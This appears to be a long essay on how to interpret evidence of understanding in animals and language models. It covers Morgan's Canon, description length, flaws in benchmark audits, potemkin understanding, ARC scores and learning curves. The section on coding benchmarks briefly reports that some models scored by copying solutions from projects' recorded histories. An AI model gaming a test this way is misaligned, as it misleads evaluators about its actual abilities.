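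In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2012) warns against both "association-blindness", the failure to consider associative explanations at all, and "simple-mindedness", the assumption that an associative explanation is better than a more cognitive one. Associative explanations are worth considering because association occurs in a wide range of species and, as Heyes notes, has a major influence on how complex human behaviour develops. She argues that to decide between the two kinds of explanation, researchers have to describe both in enough detail that they predict different results.

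The Canon remains popular. Farrar and colleagues (2021) found that over 70% of 210 researchers in animal cognition endorsed it, many of them with caveats. In a survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists reported by Voudouris, Farrar and two colleagues in 2025, respondents did not seem to regard it as a rule about association and cognition, which is how much of the literature presents it. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial about that survey, describes researchers who still value the Canon but apply it flexibly. The survey suggests that critics have partly been attacking a stricter rule than most researchers follow, though it can't show that the rule leads to true conclusions.

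Individual researchers' biases may not matter. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that the field gains most when some researchers lean towards human-like explanations, others lean against them, and the two camps compete. That could work well, as long as both camps accept the same experiments as decisive.

### What "lower" means for a language model

Morgan ranked mental processes on an evolutionary scale. In a historical study of Morgan's work, Arnet argues that the Canon works as Morgan intended only if there is a single such scale. Language models did not evolve, so they have no place on it. For the same reason, it makes no sense to count evolutionary changes in their case, or to assume, as Morgan did, that a new faculty must have helped an ancestor to survive.

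Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, adopts Sober's definition of a "higher" mechanism, which doesn't depend on ancestry. One mechanism is higher than another if it makes possible all the behaviour that the other does, and more. For example, a general procedure for adding is higher than a table of two-digit sums because it gives every answer in the table and also handles longer numbers. Researchers can therefore test for the extra abilities, and if these don't appear in circumstances where they should, that is evidence against the higher mechanism.

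Sober's definition leaves many pairs of mechanisms unranked. A complete table of two-digit sums correctly gives 85 for 47 + 38, while a rule that never carries gets it wrong. But that rule can add two twenty-digit numbers if no column needs carrying, which the table can't, so neither is higher than the other. The clock and pizza algorithms are also unranked if both can do the same additions.

Another possibility is to rank explanations by description length, the number of bits it takes to write them down. Take all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The answers run from 0 to 198, so there are 199 possible answers, and specifying one of them takes log₂ 199, or about 7.64 bits. If the table lists the answers in a fixed order, it needs

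10,000 × 7.64 ≈ 76,000 bits

The addition rule taught in school is much shorter. For each column, it has to specify the total of two digits and a possible carried 1. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and specifying which of 20 possible totals each one has takes about 4.3 bits, or roughly 860 bits in all. Even if the instructions for moving from column to column take another 600, the rule needs fewer than 1,500 bits, about a fiftieth of what the table needs. It also stays the same length for twenty-digit numbers.

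Someone who follows the Canon should start with the table, because it is the lower mechanism by Sober's definition, but someone who follows Ockham's razor should prefer the procedure, because it is simpler by description length. A critic who dismisses a model's arithmetic as "mere memorisation" because that seems simpler may therefore be defending the explanation with the longer description.

Whether a list or a rule is simpler depends on how many sums the model has to get right. A list of only some of the sums must also identify which ones it includes, which takes about 13 more bits per sum. At about 21 bits per entry, the list is shorter than the rule until it reaches roughly 70 sums. Memorisation is therefore the simpler explanation for a handful of familiar sums.

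The fact that a rule has a short description still doesn't show that training found it. A perfect table and a perfect procedure have the same loss on sums from the training text, and a large network can easily store the table's 76,000 bits. A shorter rule can also be less accurate. The never-carrying rule needs only 100 cases with ten possible digits each, or about 330 bits plus instructions, so it is shorter than the correct rule, but it gets most two-digit sums wrong.

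Description length also depends on the language of the description. In a programming language with a built-in command for addition, the rule for addition takes a few characters. A neural network has different basic operations, so a method that is short in code may be awkward to express in weights. One network learned to add using the clock algorithm, which few people would call the simplest method. A training method might have an inductive bias towards rules that are short in the network's own terms, but researchers have to test this by experiment.

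### Two uses of the razor

Both sides of the debate about whether language models understand use Ockham's razor. Sceptics argue that learning to predict text is enough to explain a model's fluent answers, so there is no need to suppose that it understands anything.

Even if learning to predict text were enough to explain a model's answers, that would be a reason not to assert that the model understands, but not yet a reason to assert that it doesn't. It is also doubtful that this explains the answers. "It learned to predict text" describes how the model came about, and training on prediction could produce a lookup table, a defective rule or a general procedure. The sceptic still has to say which of these the model uses.

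Gilestro uses the razor in the opposite direction. To call a model's behaviour mimicry is to claim that it lacks something a real thinker has, such as "real" understanding. Suppose that nobody can name any evidence that would reveal this missing ingredient. Write E for the ingredient, B for the evidence from behaviour and M for the evidence about the model's mechanism. Then, in simplified form,

P(B, M | E) / P(B, M | not E) = 1

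No result can change the odds that the model has E, so anyone who denies that it does is only repeating what they believed at the start. Gilestro complains that critics often invoke "real" understanding without saying what difference it would make. He doesn't object to unobservable things as such. Physicists can't see electrons, but experiments can detect their many independent effects.

This is a good argument against an ingredient with no consequences, but if nothing could count as evidence for E, enthusiasts have no grounds for saying that a language model has it either. The argument also doesn't count against more specific forms of scepticism. For example, the claim that some copies of BERT ignored word order predicted failures on particular sentences, and those failures occurred. Gilestro accepts this, and grants that a sceptic who says in advance what evidence would change their mind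 is doing science. He gives the example of the objection that a model's words are unconnected to perception and action, which researchers could study in models that also learn from other kinds of input.

He is less persuasive on the burden of proof. He argues that the default has shifted, so that people who flatly deny intelligence to language models now owe evidence, partly because researchers who looked inside models have not found the lookup tables that sceptics expected. He calls this the most contested of his claims. Even without a lookup table, a model could still be using partial or defective rules. Under Fitzpatrick's principle, each specific claim, positive or negative, would need its own support, so nobody would need to argue about the default.

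Loru and colleagues asked six language models to judge the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. The researchers still described the models' performance as an illusion of knowledge, because the models relied on word associations and statistics. Gilestro sees a double standard here, and he is right that a human who reached the experts' verdicts would seldom face this objection. But as the dispute over Centaur showed, we can't tell from agreement with experts how a judgement was reached, so it's fair to ask about the process as long as we ask the same about people.

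### Which simple explanations to exclude first

Researchers should still first rule out explanations based on simple mechanisms they independently know the system has, a narrower rule that these objections don't defeat. This is close to Buckner's justification for testing associative explanations. Experimenters have found basic conditioning in sea slugs, in fruit flies, and even in rats' spinal cords that had been disconnected from the brain. An animal can therefore very probably form associations, so anyone who claims that it reasons should check whether association alone could explain its behaviour. This argument relies on what researchers know about animals and doesn't depend on simple explanations being true more often.

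The known mechanisms in language models differ from those in animals. Language models can reproduce passages from their training text. GPT-4 tended to produce probable sentences when it decoded messages, and some copies of BERT ignored word order. Someone who claims that a model can add should therefore test it on sums unlikely to be in the training text and check whether accuracy depends on how common the answer is. Someone who claims that it grasps grammar should test it on sentences whose meaning changes when the same words are reordered.

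Preferring the simplest explanation means testing it first. If nobody can run the test, researchers should leave the question open instead of assuming the simpler mechanism is correct. They also shouldn't test a mechanism first just because a critic can imagine it.

Morgan's rider allows researchers to explain behaviour by a higher process if they already have independent evidence for that process. Once experiments on a network's internal activity have shown that it adds by the clock algorithm, researchers can use that algorithm to explain its answers to further sums. A critic who thinks some of those answers come from a lookup table would then need evidence for the table.

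## What does a high benchmark score show?

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions on a reasoning benchmark. The conclusion that it can reason depends on four assumptions. The questions must be new to the model, and they must be a fair sample of what reasoning involves. The model must not be able to get them right through a shortcut that doesn't require reasoning. And the scoring must be accurate.

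Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed ways of assessing it because nobody can directly observe a trait such as personality, and nobody can directly observe reasoning in a language model either.

### How researchers build benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks against this standard in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed these down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read those that remained. Almost every paper had at least one weakness.

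| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence or arguments that it measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Draws at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were also contested, so two benchmarks for "reasoning" may measure different things. Even when everyone agrees on the definition, poor sampling can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. The lack of statistics also makes small leads hard to interpret. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way,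 so a two-point lead may be due to chance.

When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are less exact than they look. The percentages also describe only what benchmark makers do and report. A benchmark could still be good even if its makers never argued for its validity, but somebody would have to check the items to find out.

### What audits of two coding tests found

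SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix. The model passes if the fix satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after three engineers had checked each task, and developers used it widely to compare models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three problems but the description mentioned only one.

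That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark. A programmer who relied only on the descriptions and failed all the faulty tasks would get at most 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%. So part of the remaining gap to 100% came from faults in the benchmark rather than from the models.

The audit also found an error in the other direction, contamination, which is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI had one model question three others about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions from memory. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID number, gave details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's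 written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's later history.

Faulty tests lower the score and contamination raises it, but we can't assume the two errors cancel. Nobody knows how much contamination raises the score, and the amount may differ from model to model.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%.

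These figures are hard to reconcile with a pass rate of 80.3%. If the engineers were right, 65.9% of the tasks were sound, and a model that passed all of them would still need 14.4 points from broken tasks to reach that rate. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are so incomplete that a partial fix passes, but the engineers gave this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. At least 5 points must therefore have come from tasks with other faults, such as tests that required something the description left out. With the agents' lower figures, this minimum is 3.6 points.

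The model may have guessed what the project's programmers would do, which takes some skill, or it may have remembered the answer or looked it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. The pass rate doesn't distinguish this shortcut from programming.

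### Why a test for people may not work for models

Even if the items are new, well chosen and correctly marked, a test that works for people could still fail for models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal argument for why. An exam contains very few of the possible questions about a subject. It works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that reveal those misunderstandings.

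Let X be all the statements that bear on a concept. For addition, one of them is "47 + 38 = 85". An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each statement valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a set S of statements, as small as possible, for which the following holds:

if f is in Fₕ, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

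Any person who gets the keystone right has understood the whole concept. If people only ever misunderstood addition by forgetting to carry, "47 + 38 = 85" would be a keystone on its own, because someone who never carries would reject it. But the earlier rule of carrying only when a column's own two digits add up to ten or more also gives 85, and it fails on 147 + 258. So this one question would be enough to test a person's understanding, but not that of a system that might have learned this rule.

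Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid for language models if the models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. A slightly weaker condition would be enough, namely that no model can have a wrong interpretation that passes the keystone. If a model does have one, they call the result "potemkin understanding".

To see how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as evidence of understanding, since we normally assume that a person who can define a haiku knows what one is. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

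| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because the researchers doubled the error rate there. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so after doubling, a score of 1 means no better than chance. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

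A definition may be a poor keystone. Teachers often want to see a pupil apply the quadratic formula before believing that the pupil understands it. To address this, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer keystones that also included several questions about examples. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions.

I find their reply to a different objection less convincing. The objection is that the tasks might be so difficult that people who know the definitions would fail them too. The researchers answer with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't report testing people on the same tasks. Their argument needs that comparison because it depends on models failing in ways that people don't. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still misjudge a case of it. The correct answers to the questions about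 bias also came from experts' judgements of Reddit posts, about which reasonable people may disagree.

The formal argument also doesn't allow for slips. An interpretation must match the correct one everywhere, so a single wrong answer counts as a misunderstanding. By that standard, someone who makes one mistake in a hundred sums doesn't understand addition. The failure rates here are too high to dismiss as occasional slips, but they don't show how much of the failure is conceptual.

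In a further experiment, models marked their own work. When a model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one, the rate of disagreement ranged from about 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a second procedure, which used questions based on a general knowledge benchmark, o3-mini disagreed with the expected mark 33% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this second rate as a lower limit on misunderstanding. But some of the answers were deliberately wrong, so a model that approved every answer would score very badly however well it understood the subject. The large difference between o3-mini's two results suggests that the figures partly measure how models mark.

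All seven models in the main experiment are now old, and the exact rates may not hold for their successors, but the logical point doesn't depend on the rates. A bar examination is evidence about a human lawyer because of what examiners know about human candidates, so anyone who gives it to a model needs separate evidence that it works for models too.

### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

Asking a model for more than its answer can help show what a high benchmark score means. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier set built around 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside.

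In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 ConceptARC puzzles and asked for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the finished grid. Each puzzle came either as an image or as text, with numbers standing for the colours. The researchers then sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong.

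In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number assigned to each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and the rule produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, an unintended rule happened to produce the right grid.

| Model (with programming tools) | Correct grids from text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids from images | Intended rule stated from images |
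|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Accuracy overstates how often the models found the intended rule in text puzzles but understates it in image puzzles, where the models often stated the right rule and then failed to produce the grid. Gemini stated the intended rule for nearly a quarter of the image puzzles, though its accuracy alone would suggest that it almost never grasps these concepts in pictures.

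People got 73% of the grids right from images, and only about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19%. People therefore gave both a correct grid and the intended rule on between 54% and 68% of puzzles, while o3 did so on at most 55% from text. People probably did better by this stricter standard, but the unclassified rules make this uncertain. It is also unclear whether people would use the same numerical tricks if they saw numbers instead of colours.

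A stated rule is also behaviour, and a model could solve the puzzle one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. This makes the rules useful evidence of how the model solved the puzzle, but not conclusive evidence, because two methods can produce the same grid. An unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake. If several rules fit the examples, choosing the one about objects reflects an inductive bias that most people share. Whether it matters that a model lacks this bias depends on whether the claim is that the model can find rules or that it finds the ones people would.

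More test items per puzzle can also expose a rule that works only some of the time. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, each with ten test grids, and tested open-weight models on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

The 23% is too strict a measure of how many puzzles the model really understood, because a solver who knew every rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would complete all ten grids only 60% of the time. But if the model had had a 63% chance of solving every grid, it would have completed about 1% of the puzzles, not 23%. So it was reliable on some puzzles and unreliable on others, which the 63% average does not show.

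The models also did better on the original ConceptARC puzzles, which have been public since 2023, with an average of 54% against 31% on the new ones. Contamination could explain the difference, but the new puzzles may just be harder. (Altering familiar items is a more direct way to tell these apart.)

### Can developers buy skill?

François Chollet, who created ARC, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is not evidence of intelligence unless we know how the system acquired it. Developers can buy almost any level of skill by building in knowledge about the task or by supplying enough training data. He therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its various weightings, his measure has roughly this form:

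intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

The difficulty of generalisation is how far a task goes beyond what the system has been prepared for. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at the same new game, the one that needed ten rounds of practice is more intelligent by this measure than the one that needed a million. Chollet defines these quantities in terms of the lengths of computer programs. Nobody can compute them exactly for a real model, so in practice the formula serves as a guide to designing tests.

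Mondorf and colleagues show that more training examples can raise a model's score. They trained a small network with about 18 million weights on their puzzles, using three examples of each, and it got 18% of the test grids right. When they trained it again with 24 examples of each, it got 77% right and overtook every large model in the study, including Qwen3.5-27B, which got 63%. The large models had seen only three examples of each puzzle, so the final scores alone don't show that the small network is the best reasoner. But the large models had far more general training beforehand, which would also count as experience under Chollet's measure.

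How efficiently a model learns doesn't settle whether it has a particular ability. If it can add any two numbers, it can add, however many examples it needed. Efficiency matters for the claim that the model will also cope with tasks nobody has prepared it for, and people often mean this when they call a model intelligent.

Chollet designed ARC to make it harder for a system to score well through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. The puzzles rely on ideas that he takes to be nearly innate in people, such as objects and counting, and the organisers keep some of the puzzles private. In a 2024 competition, the best program solved about 54% of a private set. Beger and colleagues report that a preview version of o3 then reached 76% on a different hidden set, and 88% with more computation. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's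 report *Claude Opus 5*.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments. People can solve all of them, but the best model at release scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two results from 3 September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it sees, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

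The gap of 37 points can't come from a change in the model's weights, so each score measures the model together with its harness. The foundation prefers the 62.7% score for comparing models because other models use the same harness. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do with suitable support, and it suggests the lower score partly reflects demands of the test besides working out the environments. OpenAI says the model "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

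The rise from 0.5% in March shows that such tasks are not beyond language models. It is harder to say how much of the rise came from practice on similar tasks. Developers may have trained models on many similar environments, and a score on hidden environments doesn't show how much of that training a model has had.

### What a common factor shows

Success on fifty benchmarks might impress a sceptic who would discount success on one. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single number for each model, known as a common factor, can summarise much of this pattern. That number is not necessarily a measure of general understanding.

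In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them after excluding those with technical problems. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. When the researchers paired a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark, one ability score per model predicted the answers to individual questions almost as well as two.

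The method can detect a difference when there is one. Benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests ranked the models in almost the opposite order from those that test whether it refuses harmless ones, and those pairs did need separate scores. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, may be mislabelled, because accuracy on it agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

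Benchmarks agree partly because of how they are scored. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When they divided the benchmarks only into those marked by a language model and all the rest, the effect of sharing a concept disappeared. A common factor could therefore include skill at a type of test, along with whatever the tests are supposed to measure.

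Even without that problem, a common factor describes how models differ from each other, not how any one of them works. Four models might each answer chemistry questions from one memorised table and history questions from another, with developers who have larger budgets paying for longer tables in both subjects. The model with the best chemistry score would also have the best history score, and one number per model would summarise all the results perfectly, although no model uses any ability for both subjects.

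The common factor is still useful for prediction. A new model that does well on several benchmarks will probably do well on another of the same sort, and a model that does much better on one benchmark than its other scores suggest may have had special preparation for it. But the factor is calculated from differences between models, so a general ability that every model had to the same degree would not show up in it.

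## What does the shape of a learning curve show?

A learning curve shows how a model's performance changes during training, which a single benchmark score cannot show. People often treat the shape of the curve as a clue to what the learner acquired. They take a sudden rise as a sign that the learner grasped something, and a slow rise as a sign that its habits gradually strengthened.

Löwe (2024), in *Insight under the learning lens*, traces this contrast to early studies of animals. Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with a hidden way out and concluded that animals learn by trial and error, forming associations between what they do and what follows. Wolfgang Köhler watched a chimpanzee called Sultan give up jumping for a banana hanging out of reach, pace about, and then suddenly seize a box and climb on it. He concluded that apes can solve problems by insight.

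### Hypotheses or habits?

In the 1930s the dispute moved to rats. In a typical experiment, a rat chooses between a white door and a black one. The food is always behind the white door, which may be on the left or the right. Many rats choose by position for a long time, for example by always going left, and then improve quickly. Isadore Krechevsky took this as a sign that rats test hypotheses. On his view, the rat tries "go left", drops it, and improves when it reaches "go to white".

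Kenneth Spence replied in 1936 that gradual association would produce the same pattern. In a simplified version of his argument, each cue (left, right, white and black) has a strength, and the rat chooses the door whose two cues have the higher total. A rewarded choice adds 1 to the strength of both cues of the chosen door, and an unrewarded choice subtracts 1 from both. In this example, the rat starts with a strength of 50 for left and 0 for the other cues.

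At first the rat always goes left and finds food half the time, so the gains and losses for left cancel out. But white gains 1 whenever the rat finds food and black loses 1 whenever it doesn't, so the gap between the colours grows by 1 on every trial. After a little over 50 trials, the gap is larger than left's head start and the rat begins to follow white. Its accuracy stays at 50% until then and jumps to 100% afterwards, although the associations changed at a steady rate throughout.

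Another behavioural experiment could settle this dispute, though the shape of the curve can't. Suppose the experimenter moves the food to the black door after 40 trials, while the rat is still going left. If the rat has only been testing "go left", it has learned nothing about colour, so the change should not slow its learning. On Spence's account, the rat has to undo a gap of 40 first, so it will need about 90 more trials instead of about 50.

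Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) write in *Slow or sudden* that the question is still open but that few people have studied it, because most research soon turned from individual animals to large groups.

### What averaging hides

A group's average score can rise gradually even when every learner in it improves suddenly. Suppose 100 learners each go from always wrong to always right in a single step, the first at trial 1, the second at trial 2, and so on up to trial 100. The average score rises in a straight line, from 1% at trial 1 to 50% at trial 50 and 100% at trial 100.

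A second group, in which every learner's chance of a right answer rises by one percentage point per trial, would produce the same line. The two groups would also look alike on any single trial. At trial 50, for example, about half of each would be right. To tell the groups apart, someone has to follow individual learners over several trials. From trial 46 to trial 55, 46 of the sudden learners get all ten answers right and 45 get all ten wrong. Among the gradual learners, about 98 in 100 get between two and eight right.

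William Estes warned in 1956 that infinitely many sets of individual learning curves can produce the same average curve. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies this warning to experiments in which people or animals learn to sort objects by a rule. If they discover the rule at different times, the average at each stage combines the scores of those who have found it and those who haven't. The researchers include their own earlier work in this criticism.

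Averaging can mislead even with one animal. Researchers often report one score per training session, which hides any rapid improvement within the session. According to Moore and Kuchibhotla, such averaging helps explain why neuroscientists came to think of reward learning as slow. They recommend aligning the animals' records at the point where each reaches some standard of performance, instead of at the start of training. But if the standard is the first run of five right answers, even an animal that guesses at random will seem to improve suddenly, because the researcher has selected a lucky streak. A control group with nothing to learn would reveal this problem.

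Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual animals' learning curves in 2004 and argued that the smooth group curve is largely a product of averaging. But individual curves don't always rise abruptly either. Harris used the type of curve they had suggested to analyse individual rats learning to approach a food tray, and found that responding often started late but then rose fairly gradually. A different formula, in which learning grows steadily from the first trial and the rat starts to respond only once learning passes a threshold, fitted each rat's data equally well. A late start in responding is therefore weak evidence that the rat began learning late.

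### Learning before it shows

In experiments that Moore and Kuchibhotla describe, thirsty mice heard one of two tones. Licking after the first tone brought water, and licking after the second brought a short time-out. On ordinary trials the mice improved slowly, because for a long time they licked after both tones. The researchers also mixed in a few trials with no water available. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on these trials than on ordinary ones. Rats and ferrets showed nearly the same difference on a range of tasks.

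Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the mice learned what the tones meant quickly, perhaps within a few dozen trials, but took longer to act on it when water was available. Thirst may have made them lick too readily, or they may have been exploring. The ordinary learning curve would then mostly show performance catching up with competence. The trials without water still test behaviour, and the mice may have treated them differently for some other reason, but they show that one animal can have two learning curves for the same pair of tones at the same time.

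The apparent timing of learning also depends on what is measured. The mice began to hesitate after the wrong tone well before they stopped licking in response to it, so a researcher who recorded only whether a mouse licked would have dated the learning too late.

### Sudden switches in a gradual network

Spence showed that gradual learning could produce a jump. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) compared such a learner with people on the same task.

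Ninety-nine people watched clouds of moving dots and pressed one of two keys in response. The direction of movement determined the right key, but on the hardest trials only 5% of the dots moved together. The dots were also either orange or purple. The colour was random for the first 400 trials, then began to predict the right key as well, without any announcement. On the hardest trials, people had been getting only about 60% right from the movement, so a large improvement had to come from using colour.

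The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on those trials. They called a switch sudden if the curve was steeper at its midpoint than every curve in a control group of 20 people, for whom colour never became useful. By this measure, 49 of the 99 switched suddenly, on average 130 trials after colour became useful. Of those 49, 39 later said that they had used colour. Another 18 people said the same, but their curves weren't steep enough to count as sudden, so some of them may have learned the rule gradually.

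The researchers then trained 99 very small networks, each matched to one person's accuracy at judging movement. A network has two inputs, and it multiplies each by two adjustable numbers, a weight and a gate:

output = (motion gate × motion weight × motion) + (colour gate × colour weight × colour) + noise

A positive output means one key and a negative output the other. After every trial, training adjusts the weights and gates slightly to reduce

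½(output − right answer)² + λ(|motion gate| + |colour gate|)

where the right answer is +1 or −1 and λ is 0.07. The second part is L1 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the gates. It pulls a gate towards zero unless the input behind it helps to reduce the error. The researchers also added a little random noise to every adjustment. The learning rule stays the same from the first trial to the last, and no part of the network looks for a new strategy.

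Even so, 46 of the 99 networks switched to colour suddenly by the same standard, after an average of 175 trials. Networks matched to people who had switched were not noticeably more likely to switch than the others, so which networks switched seems to have depended on chance.

The noise and the penalty together explain how this happens. While colour is random, the penalty keeps the colour gate almost shut. The penalty doesn't apply to the colour weight, so noise can push it well away from zero without affecting any choice. Once colour becomes useful, the pressure to open the gate is proportional to the weight behind it. Leaving out the noise, the gate starts to open if

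0.22 × |colour weight| × shortfall > 0.07

Here 0.22 is the average strength of the colour signal, and the shortfall is how far the output still is from the right answer. With a shortfall of 1, the weight has to exceed about 0.32. If movement already takes the network halfway to the right answer, the weight has to exceed about 0.64. Löwe and colleagues found that when colour became useful, the average weight was 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others. The weight grows faster as the gate widens, and the gate opens faster as the weight grows, so the network's use of colour accelerates.

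The researchers tested this explanation by changing the networks. When they gave new networks the colour and motion weights typical of those that had switched, the share that made a sudden switch rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. No network switched suddenly without noise in the adjustments, but all of them did when there was enough noise. A larger λ made sudden switches rarer and later. When the researchers penalised the square of the gates instead, or removed the penalty, the networks began using colour sooner and at roughly the same time as each other, unlike people.

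The experiment shows that gradual learning can produce a sudden switch, so a switch need not come from a special insight process. It does not show that people lack such a process. If we expect learners both with and without one to switch suddenly, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and observing a switch barely changes the odds between the two.

The resemblance to people is also partly by design. The researchers set the learning speed to match the human average, and chose L1 regularisation because they expected it to delay the network's use of colour. Colour was one of only two inputs, so the network never had to identify it as something that might matter, which may be the hard part for a person. Löwe and colleagues do not claim that the networks experience anything like an "aha" moment.

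### Jumps between small and large models

With language models, "learning curve" can refer to several kinds of plot. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reserve the term for performance plotted against the number of training examples, and call a plot against training steps a training curve. A third kind plots performance against model size or computing budget. Each point on it is a different model, so a jump between two points doesn't show that any model learned suddenly.

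The best-known jumps are of this third kind. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, accuracy stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these jumps can come from how researchers score the answers.

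Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a right answer is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | All ten tokens right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

When the model's accuracy on single tokens rises from 0.50 to 0.80, its accuracy on whole answers hardly improves. The smaller rise from 0.80 to 0.99 improves whole-answer accuracy a great deal. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* describes the same effect in older research on learning, where marking each action as simply correct or incorrect can turn a curve that rises fastest at the start into an S-shaped one. According to its summary of the 2023 reply, scoring on a continuous scale made one model's curve smooth again.

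This is a good reason not to infer a sudden internal change from a jump in exact-answer accuracy, but the jump can still matter. Someone who needs a ten-digit sum can't use one with two wrong digits, so for them the model becomes useful at the steep part of the curve. Some jumps also appear on continuous measures. In the dot experiment, average reaction times on the hardest trials fell from 972 to 819 milliseconds around the switch.
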